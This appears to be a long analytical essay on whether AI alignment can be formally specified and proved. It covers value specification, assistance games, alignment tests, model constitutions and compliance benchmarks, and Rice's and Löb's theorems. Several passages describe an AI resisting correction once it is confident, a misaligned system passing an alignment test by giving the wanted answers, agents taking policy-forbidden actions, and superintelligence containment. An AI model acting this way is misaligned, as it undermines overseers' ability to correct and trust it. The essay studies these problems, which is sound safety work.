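Even if developers controlled every step of an AI's training, they would still have to decide what the training should produce. To prove they had succeeded, they would have to state that decision mathematically. Engineers can do this for security requirements. The HACMS researchers, for example, could require a quadcopter to discard any message without the right credentials, which software can check. Software has no comparable way to determine whether a hospital pharmacy treats its patients fairly.

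MIRI wrote in 2013 that specifying friendliness seems much harder than specifying security or safety, because it "involves a heavy dose of philosophy, and humans are notoriously bad at philosophy". People can disagree about values even when they agree on all the facts. Suppose a pharmacy can afford either a drug that gives one patient five more years of life or a drug that gives twenty patients four more months each. The second drug adds more time in total, nearly seven years, but two doctors who know this may still disagree about which choice is right. A specification has to include an answer or a method for reaching one, and a proof that an AGI meets the specification would be equally valid whichever answer or method it included.

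### What happens to a value that somebody leaves out

Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) collects several of MIRI's older descriptions of the problem. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. The broom's objective included filling the cauldron but nothing else Mickey cared about. In an older essay by Yudkowsky, you wish for your mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, and the wish comes true in a way that may kill her. You could add her survival to the wish, but then she might live with terrible burns, so you would have to add her health too. Yudkowsky grants that the list must end somewhere, since a brain is finite, but it could still be very long.

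Omitting a value from an objective does the most harm when that value competes with something the objective includes. Suppose the pharmacists have 100 hours a week, can fill five prescriptions an hour, and spend 20 of those hours explaining medicines to patients. If an AI plans their week to maximise the number of prescriptions, it will remove all the time for explanations, because the pharmacists could fill five more prescriptions in each of those hours. A manager who made small changes to last year's timetable would probably keep some of that time.

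Giving a value slightly the wrong weight does much less damage than leaving it out. If the benefit of explaining medicines grows with the square root of the time spent, and 20 hours is the best amount, an objective that undervalues that benefit by 10 per cent still leaves about 16 hours. So a specification of values may not need perfect numbers, but it must include everything important that an optimiser could trade away.

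Context makes human values harder to specify. MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, gives the example of an AI told to cure cancer "without doing anything bad". People understand the phrase because they share a culture, but MIRI considers it implausible that anyone could write out such intentions for a machine, even for simple tasks. The agenda compares this to recognising cats in photographs, which nobody can write a rule for but a system can learn from examples. MIRI therefore wasn't proposing that programmers write a complete list of human values. The alternatives try to define the values indirectly or have the AI learn them.

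### Defining values by what people would conclude

EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes the indirect approach as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. The best-known version is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI would work out what we would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we would like to be, and had developed further together. It would do this for humanity as a whole and look for wishes that converge.

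For example, if somebody asks for box 1 because they think it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box 2, the AI would give them box 2. Where people's extrapolated wishes conflict, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to keep several futures open rather than choose between them itself. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, presents this approach as a way to avoid programming in any particular moral theory.

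If the procedure were written in mathematics, one could in principle prove that an AI's actions follow from it. The proof would take the procedure for granted, even though many of the original disputes remain unresolved within it. A person who learned economics first and then read the testimony of famine survivors might reach different conclusions from someone who did the reverse, and "if we knew more" doesn't specify which order to use. An older version of the LessWrong entry points out that humanity's values may also fail to converge. It quotes the judgement that writing such a program with ordinary programming skills would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless", and adds that Yudkowsky considered the essay obsolete almost as soon as he published it.

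The proposal may also aim higher than safety requires. Barnett reads it as the best outcome to hope for if every part of alignment goes well. When Yudkowsky later explained why he thought alignment was so difficult, he asked only for an AI that wasn't almost certain to kill everyone. A specification of that requirement would be far shorter, though it would still have to define a person and what it means to cause a death.

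Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make the idea precise. Roughly, the AI's goal is whatever a mathematically described person would decide on after thinking for a very long time under ideal conditions. Nobody has to carry out the deliberation, because the definition fixes an answer, much as "the billionth digit of pi" fixes a digit before anyone has calculated it. The AI acts on its best guess about that answer.

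Because this defines the goal precisely, one could try to prove that an AI chooses the actions it expects to score best by that goal. The proof wouldn't show that the mathematical description captures the person, that someone who thinks for thousands of years in isolation stays sane, or that the AI's guesses about the result are any good. No one could check those guesses by running the calculation, because it would take far too long. Christiano didn't consider his formalisation an adequate solution. He claimed only that, to his knowledge, it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

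One reason to keep trying, according to Arbital, is that a formula for finding out what people value could be much shorter than a full description of what they value. But Arbital also reported that, as of 2017, every formal proposal of this kind had been rejected immediately.

### Keeping the AI uncertain

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, would leave the AI uncertain about what people want and have it learn from them. He calls the mathematical version an assistance game. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) describes the original 2016 form as a game in which a human and a robot both try to maximise the same reward, but only the human knows what it is.

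Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to let people stop it. Suppose it has a plan that it believes has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 20 per cent chance of costing them 20. If it goes ahead, the expected value is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

If the robot asks first, and the human approves only good plans, a harmful plan is never carried out and the expected value is 8. The robot does better by asking, even though it already rates the plan as probably good.

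The advantage of asking shrinks if people make mistakes. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking has an expected value of 8 − 12e, which is better than going ahead only when e is below a third. The advantage also shrinks as the robot learns. Once the robot is 99 per cent sure of the plan, asking is better only if the human is wrong less than about 2 per cent of the time. A robot that has learned all it can has little reason to defer, and if it has learned the wrong thing, it will resist just when people need to correct it. Arbital calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

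A proof about an assistance game shows which strategy is best for a player in that game. It assumes that the robot's range of possible rewards includes the true one, and that the robot correctly models how people's behaviour reflects their preferences. A person who keeps buying cigarettes might want to smoke, or might want to quit but be unable to. If the robot's model treats every purchase as evidence of wanting to smoke, each purchase by someone who wants to quit will make the robot more confident of the wrong answer. Applying the proof to a trained network would also require showing that the network plays the game, which depends on its weights. Assistance games therefore replace a list of values with a theory of how people reveal them, which may be easier to write but can also be wrong.

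### A driving test for values

Brown and colleagues point out that assistance games are meant to give the robot the human's values but provide no way to check that it has them. They propose testing the robot with questions, which they compare to a driving test. They aim for a short test that any robot can take and only aligned robots pass.

They define alignment in terms of a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. A robot's policy π is aligned to within ε if, in every state s,

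V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε

V*(s) is the highest expected reward that any policy could achieve from state s onwards, and V^π(s) is the expected reward from the robot's policy. Both use the human's reward function, so the difference is how much expected reward the human loses by leaving the robot in charge. Exact alignment means ε is zero.

The test assumes that reward is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers describing a state:

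R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

Each φ is a feature and each w is the weight it gets. Suppose a delivery robot has two features, the number of deliveries it makes and the units of damage it causes. The human prefers one delivery without damage to two deliveries with one unit of damage. The first option scores w_delivery and the second scores 2w_delivery + w_damage, so a robot shares the preference only if

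w_delivery + w_damage < 0

On a graph with one weight on each axis, the points that satisfy this condition are those on one side of a straight line. With more features, the line becomes a flat surface, and the side that satisfies the condition is called a half-space.

| Weights (delivery, damage) | One delivery, no damage | Two deliveries, one unit of damage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −3) | 1 | −1 | Pass |
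| (1, −0.5) | 1 | 1.5 | Fail |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | −2 | Pass |

The robot in the last row passes because it gives deliveries a negative weight. It can be ruled out with a second question, which asks whether the human prefers one delivery without damage to no delivery. The human does, so w_delivery must be positive. A third question can rule out robots that are too cautious. If the human prefers six deliveries with one unit of damage to one delivery without damage, then 5w_delivery + w_damage must be positive. With w_delivery set at 1, the three answers together put w_damage between −5 and −1.

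Brown and colleagues call the region where all the half-spaces overlap the aligned reward polytope. They prove that if the half-spaces include one for every choice between a best action and a worse one in a given environment, any rational robot whose weights lie inside the region is exactly aligned in that environment, even if its weights differ from the human's. The inequalities have to be strict to exclude a robot whose weights are all zero, which is indifferent between all actions and might do anything.

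The resulting tests can be very short. In one small grid world, the human gives 50 points for reaching the goal and subtracts 1 for each ordinary square and 50 for each water square. Two questions are enough to verify any rational robot that uses the same features. One checks that the robot prefers reaching the goal to walking further, and the other checks that it prefers ordinary squares to water.

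If we add a third feature to the delivery robot, the number of private letters it opens, the three questions don't test its weight. None of their options involves opening a letter, so the weight is multiplied by zero in every comparison. Robots with weights (1, −3, −100) and (1, −3, 100) therefore both pass, although the second would open every letter it could find.

Brown and colleagues' theorem still holds. In a building with no letters, the two robots behave identically and both are aligned. The second becomes dangerous if somebody moves it to a building with a post room. A tester can prevent this by asking whether the robot prefers a delivery with no letters opened to the same delivery with one opened. The robot passes only if its privacy weight is negative. But the tester has to think of privacy first, and if the features don't include letters, the tester can't ask about them.

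Brown and colleagues prove a second theorem that seems to avoid the problem of moving between buildings: two specially built environments are enough to verify a rational robot for every environment with the same states and reward function. The tester must be able to construct any environment, however strange, and read the robot's entire policy in it. The tester also needs a reward function that covers all the states, and the test won't check any value that function omits.

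They describe the assumption of shared features as their biggest, and offer a partial defence. Features can be arbitrarily complex, including ones learned by a neural network, and other researchers have built robots that detect when their features can't explain what a person does and request new ones. Requesting new features would help if somebody objected to an opened letter, but not during a test in which nobody had any reason to mention letters.

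The theorems also assume that the robot maximises a reward of this form and that its answers reflect that reward. Nobody knows how to find such weights in a language model, or whether it has any. A misaligned system that knew what the tester wanted could give the right answers. Watching the robot without questioning it can't establish exact alignment either, because a robot that acts correctly in some state today might act differently in the same state tomorrow.

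Brown and colleagues also tested the method on a driving simulator. With a simulated human who had a fixed reward function, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. A pilot study with real people produced a test that was right 72 per cent of the time. This result is preliminary, but the drop in accuracy suggests that any proof that represents a person by a reward function may not hold for real people.

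### Do language models already know what we value?

Barnett argues that language models have made specifying human values much easier than MIRI expected. He distinguishes between an AI understanding human values, caring about them, and giving people a usable function for judging outcomes. Understanding alone wouldn't provide that function, because the AI might lie or stay silent. But GPT-4 usually gave sensible answers to moral questions and did what people meant, even when that differed from what they literally said. Barnett therefore expected developers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and get answers about as reliable as an ordinary person's.

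In his account, MIRI's researchers reply that they never doubted an advanced AI would understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to pursue them. MIRI's agenda had used contraception as an example. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but knowing this doesn't make them want to stop using contraceptives. Similarly, an AI could describe exactly what its developers had wanted and still do something else.

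Barnett accepts that difference and says he isn't claiming GPT-4 cares about human values. He objects that MIRI used to present both problems as hard. In the 2017 talk, Soares drew one arrow for getting the objective right and another for making the AI pursue it, and said that both needed critical work. Rob Bensinger of MIRI conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language so well so early. Barnett has the stronger argument about the history. But the difference still matters for safety, because a model can judge outcomes well when asked but choose its own actions on some other basis.

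Barnett's function could serve as a formal specification that a proof refers to, because a model with fixed weights is a precise calculation. "This model rates the plan as good" has an exact meaning, unlike "the plan is good". But the proof would show only how the model rates the plan, and someone would still have to argue that the model's ratings reflect what people value.

That argument is harder to defend when another system searches for plans that win approval, because the search will find the rare bad ones that the model wrongly approves. Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, and says that MIRI, in its own essays, asked only for the judgements you would make yourself. That is a fair reading, but people rarely face that kind of search, and a standard that works for giving advice may be too low when a powerful optimiser is searching for plans the model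 will approve.

### Written constitutions

Companies now publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's first set of principles, from 2022, had fewer than 350 words, and *Living constitutions* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying they chose them "in an ad-hoc manner for research purposes". Much fuller versions followed in 2023 and 2026. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The Model Spec is written in English, so "formal" here means only "official".

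OpenAI researchers have measured how closely the company's models follow its Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 prompts covering 225 parts of the document. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 per cent. The prompts were mostly everyday requests, not attempts to trick the model, and Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

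Outside tests that put more pressure on the models give worse results. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, turned both companies' documents into separate rules and tested each rule with a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to push the model into breaking it. They counted a rule as a hard constraint if the original used a word such as "must". GPT-4o violated OpenAI's hard constraints in 58 of 160 tests (36 per cent). Claude Haiku 4.5 violated Anthropic's hard constraints in none of 88 tests, and a Claude Sonnet model violated them in three of 87.

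Because the main judge was a Claude model, Rhodes and Singer had Google and OpenAI models rescore a sample of the answers. GPT-4o's violation rate ranged from 22.5 to 42.5 per cent depending on the judge, while neither Claude model's rate exceeded 7.4 per cent. Part of the gap comes from the documents, since Anthropic's was easier for every model in the study to follow. In a smaller set of tests using OpenAI's hard constraints, the newer GPT-5.5 had a violation rate of 32 per cent, compared with 41.5 per cent for GPT-4o.

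Agents show an even wider spread. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to*, a set of tests from 2026, put 16 models in situations where some actions would break their own makers' usage policies. Claude Opus 4.8 took a forbidden action in 2 per cent of runs and Grok 4.3 in 79 per cent. Nine of the models broke the policies in most of their runs. Usage policies are mainly rules for customers, so a violation isn't quite the same as a model ignoring its constitution.

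Developers can improve these figures. Anthropic found that training on documents and example answers that fit Claude's constitution, along with varied reinforcement learning tasks, reduced bad behaviour in tests unlike the training. In July 2026 Anthropic also reported that Claude Opus 5 scored particularly high on following the constitution, though the company was assessing its own model. A written document can therefore shape a model's behaviour a good deal, but to serve as a specification for a proof, it would have to determine whether any given behaviour is allowed.

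### Who decides what the words mean?

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tests written specifications of model behavior using more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two reasonable values. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve its IT costs. A model can do as the user asks or be honest about the uncertainty.

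Five OpenAI models all broke the Model Spec in 9.7 per cent of cases when their answers to such requests differed most, but in only 0.7 per cent when their answers were similar. If five very different answers all count as violations, there may be no answer that satisfies the document, and Zhang and colleagues did find principles that contradicted each other. Where no answer satisfies it, full compliance can't be proved, however good the model is. Zhang and colleagues chose the requests to cause conflict, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use.

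The judges' verdicts differed too. Three strong models were given the whole Model Spec to judge whether each answer complied, and any two gave the same verdict only about 70 per cent of the time. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same words. Guo and Wolfe had a milder version of this problem. They say the Model Spec should in theory be enough for the grader, but grading was more accurate when they added a short note to each prompt explaining what compliance meant in that case.

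A specification can be clear but wrong. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested a passage of the Model Spec on preventing imminent harm, which required the model to admit its lack of expertise and give only generic advice. Models that explained how to perform CPR therefore failed, although the advice could have saved a life. Even when each company's model judged its own answers, which should favour the company, Anthropic's models followed its document 82 per cent of the time, OpenAI's 76 per cent and Google's 64 per cent. The CPR case shows that some of these failures come from faults in the document.

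Lawyers have long experience of vague rules. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that the researchers who first trained models on written principles saw a "potentially huge problem" with telling an AI to do what is good for humanity, because the AI has to decide what the phrase means. Rules of interpretation can narrow the choice, but they need interpreting too. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tried two remedies from American law, giving models instructions on how to read a rule and repeatedly rewriting rules to make them less ambiguous. Both showed early promise in making interpretations more consistent, but consistent judges can still share a wrong reading, as the ones in the CPR test apparently did.

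One way to get a formal specification from such a document is to name a particular model as its official interpreter. This has the same weakness as Barnett's function, and the results can depend heavily on which model is chosen. Rhodes and Singer found that changing the model used as judge moved one model's overall compliance score by as much as 22 percentage points, although it hardly changed the ranking of the models.

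Another way is to translate the document into precise rules, one clause at a time. This works for some clauses. Guo and Wolfe test whether a model follows a developer's instruction to answer only with a single haiku, even when the user asks for three, and a program could check most of that by counting lines and syllables. But Rhodes and Singer found that their translations tended to lose a rule's qualifications, which made models look less compliant than they were. Their method also discarded many passages that described how the model behaves without stating a rule. A human expert reviewed a small sample of the discarded passages from the companies' documents and judged more than half to be binding.

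Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) weighs clear rules against "good judgment and sound values" that a model applies in context, and generally prefers judgement. Rules are easier to check, but the company wants Claude to cope with situations that no rule covers. A proof that Claude follows the constitution would need a mathematical definition of good judgement, which is close to what Anthropic was trying to avoid writing.

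## Do impossibility theorems rule out a proof of alignment?

Mathematicians proved long ago that no method can predict the behaviour of every program. This does not rule out a proof about one system whose builders designed it to have one, though some researchers cite it as a reason to think that trying to prove alignment is pointless. Nobody has yet written a specification of human values that such a proof could use.

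### Rice's theorem and the halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell the two apart in every case. Suppose a program H could take any program and input and correctly output "halts" or "runs forever". Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H outputs. If H outputs "halts", D loops forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

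Henry Gordon Rice extended this in 1953 to almost any question about what programs do. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given behavioural property, if some programs have that property and others don't. For example, no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever print the letter X. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is longer than 100 lines, which anyone can check by counting.

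The usual proof shows that a detector for the property would also solve the halting problem. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this argument to harm. Suppose a procedure could always tell whether running a program would harm people. For any program T, we can write a new program that first runs T and then does something harmful. Running T on an isolated computer can't hurt anybody, so the new program does harm exactly when T halts. The harm detector would therefore reveal whether T halts. Since no procedure can do that for every T, no procedure can detect harm in every program.

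For example, a program for the hospital pharmacy might check the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and order a lethal dose if it finds one. Most mathematicians believe that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it, so nobody can be certain that the program is harmless. The hospital would reject the program without needing to settle that question.

### Does the theorem apply to a superintelligence?

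Alfonseca and colleagues conclude from Rice's theorem that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible. They assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any other program, and that it can take at least one harmful action. Predicting whether the machine will do harm then requires predicting whether it will do harm for every program it might simulate. They acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but they say a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change can't be restricted in this way.

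A few weeks later, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published a reply. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that engineers only have to predict the particular programs they build, not arbitrary ones. Its example is a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes, which can be proved safe by reading it. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

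CSER also rejects the assumption about simulation. A person with a pencil and enough paper could carry out any program, but people choose their calculations for reasons. Designers could likewise build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

This second reply is weaker than it was in 2021, because programming agents now write and run new code all day. But a system can run arbitrary programs and still have proved properties, as the seL4 kernel does. Its users can load any program they like, and the proof about the kernel still holds even if nobody can tell whether that program will ever finish. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any AI expressive enough for AGI will behave in undecidable ways. As the seL4 example illustrates, this argument doesn't show that every important fact about such an AI is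 undecidable.

Alfonseca and colleagues add that in practice, the best we can hope for is a small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. That is true of a procedure that has to answer yes or no every time. A checker that approves a program only when given a valid proof that it is safe need never approve a harmful one. It errs only by rejecting safe programs, probably including the one that looks for an even number. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no method of certifying a highly expressive AGI can be infallible, tractable and complete (able to certify every safe system) at once. Engineers who verify software have always given up completeness, accepting that their methods will fail to certify some safe programs.

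Rice's theorem therefore excludes a checker that correctly sorts all programs into safe and unsafe. It doesn't exclude a checker that is right whenever it approves a program, or a proof about a particular system when such a proof exists. CSER's reply helps people who want to design an AI together with its proof much more than it helps those who want to verify a model after training, because nobody designed the trained network to be provable. CSER also concedes that a program can be predictable in principle and still have consequences that nobody foresees.

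### Settling 181 million cases

Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to illustrate the difficulty. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. The more states a machine has, the longer its table. A busy beaver is a machine that halts after writing at least as many symbols as any other halting machine with the same number of states. No general method can identify busy beavers for every number of states.

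When they wrote, the answer was known only for machines with fewer than five states. With five, the best candidate was a machine from 1989 that stops after 47,176,870 steps, but about 40 others seemed to run forever and nobody had proved that they did. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, settled the closely related question of how many steps a five-state machine can take before it halts. They used the Coq proof checker to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, and found that the maximum is 47,176,870 steps. It was the first new Busy Beaver value in more than 40 years.

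The halting problem is undecidable, but these 181 million cases of it have been solved. Undecidability means that no single method works for machines of every size, so even a slightly larger machine may need a new idea. A six-state machine found in 2010 runs for more than 10^36,534 steps before it stops. A program is much easier to verify if programmers write it together with its proof, because they can avoid anything they don't know how to prove. But nobody designs a trained network to be understood, so someone verifying one can't assume that a small network will be easy.

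### What if every system has to halt?

If the trouble comes from programs that may never finish, developers could build only systems that always do. Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose this in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They assume that somebody has already written a "judge", a function J(i, o) that returns true if the output o is acceptable for the input i. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of simple steps, such as additions and multiplications, so it always halts. If its input is L bits long, a computer could run the network on all 2^L possible inputs and check each output with the judge.

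This makes the question decidable, but deciding it for an input of only 1,000 bits would take about 10^301 runs. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. The system runs the judge on each output before releasing it, and if the judge returns false, it substitutes a standard output that the judge accepts. If the hospital's judge only checks that a dose is within the limit, the system could replace any excessive dose with zero. The proof is then very short, because every dose that leaves the system has passed the judge or is zero, whatever the network's weights are. Nobody has to verify the network itself, and even if it contains a backdoor, a forbidden dose can't get past the filter.

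Loops complicate this. A language model writes one token after another until it produces a marker that ends the text, and it might never produce one, so developers impose a maximum length. An agent adds another loop, in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Melo and colleagues would give the whole system a counter that forces it to stop. Alternatively, they would give it a utility function of the form

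U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)

Here R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a penalty that rises with time t until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter is safer because the utility function stops the system only if the system maximises U, and nobody can yet prove that sort of claim about a trained network.

They also want the limit to be practical, and suggest 2^80 steps as an example. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would need about 38 million years to reach that limit. A million such computers would still need 38 years, so a limit that matters in theory can be far too high to protect anyone.

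Melo and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't make the system aligned. A pharmacy AI that stops after a single order can still place a lethal one. With the filter, we can prove only that the judge accepts each output, and nobody knows how to write a judge that captures human values. A judge that checks orders one at a time may also approve five doses that are each within the limit but poisonous together.

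Halting isn't always necessary either, since the safety certificates for small neural controllers cover a system that runs forever. It is most useful where somebody has to wait for an answer before checking it. A developer can prove that such a system releases no answer without the judge's approval, but this doesn't prove that the judge is right.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Rice's theorem does not rule out a checker that may answer "don't know", but another limit applies to such a checker. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a paper from a 2026 conference on responsible computing, Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no AI system can have all three properties named in the title. The result depends heavily on how they define these properties.

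A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. It may abstain, but every answer it has any chance of giving must be correct, even if it chooses its answers at random. A group of people trust a system if each of them assumes that it is accurate, whether because of a proof, a long record of tests, a mistake or anything else. A system has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

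The proof is easiest to understand in a version about harm. Let A be an AI that checks programs for harm, always finishes, and does nothing harmful itself. Let G be a program that runs A on G's own code. If A answers "harmless", G does something harmful. Otherwise, G prints a greeting and stops.

An accurate A can't answer "harmless", because G would then do harm. It can't answer "harmful" either, because G would then only print a greeting. So A has to abstain, and G is harmless. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can use this argument to prove that G is harmless, which is an answer that A can never give. By the definition above, A doesn't have human-level reasoning.

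Panigrahy and Sharan prove their main theorem for the question of whether a program always halts. The program in their proof receives a record of a supposed run of A and checks it step by step, so the proof works even if A sometimes runs forever.

The definition of human-level reasoning is so demanding that a system able to solve every other problem in mathematics would fail it by abstaining on G. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that their result concerns the worst case and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

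The person's proof takes A's accuracy as a premise, so if nobody trusts A, nobody has this proof, and A's failure to certify G no longer counts against it. Oddly, A could therefore stop counting as having human-level reasoning because somebody began to trust it, even though its abilities hadn't changed.

The person has an advantage because G's behavior doesn't depend on their answer. A different version of G could wait for a particular pharmacist to say whether it is harmless, and then do the opposite of what she says. She couldn't answer correctly, but a colleague who trusts her could. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that people reason better than machines in general. They note that a second AI could be trained to certify G, but somebody could then write a new program that defeats the second AI in the same way.

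Relaxing the requirements doesn't remove the problem. Suppose we ask only that when A assigns probability p to a program halting, the true probability is within 0.25 of p. For any such A that always finishes, there is still a program on which A has to abstain, even though the program halts at least 99 per cent of the time. A time limit of the kind Melo and colleagues recommend makes the question answerable but doesn't help much, because the answer can be slow to compute. For any number of steps T, there is a program with a short proof, assuming A is accurate, that it won't finish within T steps, but A has to run for almost T steps before it can output that answer.

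The theorem rules out a trusted checker that never errs and can also settle every case that any person can. An accurate, trusted checker that sometimes abstains is still possible, and that is all a hospital needs, since it can refuse to install G. This would be a serious loss only if useful programs often resembled G. Many useful programs now call an AI model, and the same model may well review their code, but they aren't normally written to do the opposite of its verdict.

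### Löb's theorem

Self-reference arises more naturally when an AI judges its own successor, because the successor may reason the same way. In 2005, Yudkowsky hoped that an AI would prove each change to its own code correct before making it. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, his 2013 paper with Marcello Herreshoff, describes a serious obstacle to this.

The obstacle is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a proof system, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Such a system can express statements about its own proofs. Write □P for the statement "T proves P". Anyone who relies on T believes that whatever it proves is true, which for a single statement P is

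□P → P

One would expect T to be able to prove this for every P. Löb's theorem says that it can't, unless T is inconsistent:

if T proves □P → P, then T proves P

So T can vouch for its own proof of P only when it can already prove P.

The argument uses a sentence S that states, "If T proves S, then P." Suppose that T proves □P → P, and reason within T. If T proves S, it also proves that it proves S, because checking a proof is mechanical. T then proves P, since S and the fact that T proves S together imply P. By our supposition, P is true. So if T proves S, then P. This is S itself, so T has proved S. T also proves that it has proved S, and therefore proves P.

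The argument applies to any statement P. For example, if T could prove "if T proves that 1 = 2, then 1 = 2", it would also prove that 1 = 2.

### Why an agent can't approve its own equal

LessWrong's *tiling agents* describes an agent that creates a similar or slightly better version of itself, which creates another, and so on, like repeating tiles on a floor. The first agent needs a reason to believe that the later ones will keep its goals.

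Suppose the hospital's AI may act only after it finds a proof in T that the action is safe. Building a faster successor that obeys the same rule is itself an action, so the AI must first prove in T that all of the successor's orders will be safe.

By reading the successor's code, the AI can prove that the successor will place an order only if T proves the order safe. It then has to get from "T proves that this order is safe" to "this order is safe". It needs that step for every order the successor might place, but by Löb's theorem, T allows it only for orders that T can already prove safe. The AI could look for those proofs one by one, but then it would have to know the orders in advance, and it wants a better successor partly because the successor will think of orders that it hasn't. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's "Vingean principle",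 which is that a theory of such trust has to allow for an agent that can't predict what the other will do.

So the AI has to reject a successor that follows its own standard of caution exactly. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* takes an example of this kind as evidence that no containment can be foolproof. Löb's theorem doesn't show that, because it limits only what the AI can prove about T from inside T, and the hospital's engineers aren't confined to T.

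The engineers could work in a stronger system that includes the axiom that whatever T proves is true. In that system, they could prove that an entire line of successors is safe, provided that each one acts only on proofs in T and builds only successors with the same restriction. They would have to believe the extra axiom, but they already rely on it when they let the first AI act on T's proofs. However, the restriction would prevent every successor from ever adopting a better proof system.

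Alternatively, each agent could use a stronger system than its successor, which would let it prove that the successor's system is reliable. But the systems would then get weaker with every generation, so an AI that is supposed to improve would gradually lose some of its ability to reason.

Gumbau Mezquita makes a broader claim, derived from Rice's theorem, that no algorithm can determine from a self-modifying system's present safety whether it will still be safe after its next change. On this view, a certificate of safety can last only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing. But, as before, developers don't have to allow arbitrary changes. They can require each new version to come with a proof that it has a given property, and have a fixed checker outside the AI's control verify the proof. The system's behaviour could then change a great deal while the property still held. Gumbau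 Mezquita would fairly count this as giving up some generality, but the hospital might not need that generality.

Löb's theorem prevents an agent from proving, in its own system, that everything the system proves is true. People can still prove from outside the system that a series of successive agents will keep a property, and an agent can still approve a particular change when it can prove the result directly.

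### Trust without proof

Another way around the obstacle is to stop requiring certainty. As Demski and colleagues recount, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. This removes the obstacle for such agents, but he didn't show that they would trust their successors.

The best-known positive result is *Logical Induction*, published in 2016 by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and revises those probabilities as it finds more proofs. It works rather like a betting market whose prices are the probabilities. Its defining property is that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

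From this property, Garrabrant and colleagues proved a form of self-trust. Roughly, for a statement φ and a probability p,

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) is at least about p

Conditional on assigning φ a probability above 90 per cent next year, the inductor now assigns φ a probability of at least about 90 per cent. It can do this without the information it will have gained by then.

The word "about" is needed to avoid the paradoxes. Take the sentence "The inductor gives this sentence a probability below 50 per cent." If the inductor were confident that it was true or false, it would be wrong, so its probability settles very close to 50 per cent. The exact theorem also makes the threshold gradual, so that a future probability only just above p counts in part.

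This kind of trust has limits that matter for safety. It becomes accurate only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that takes, and the known algorithm is far too slow for practical use. It also covers only beliefs, so an agent may be right to trust its successor's mathematics without knowing whether the successor will use it for the same purposes.

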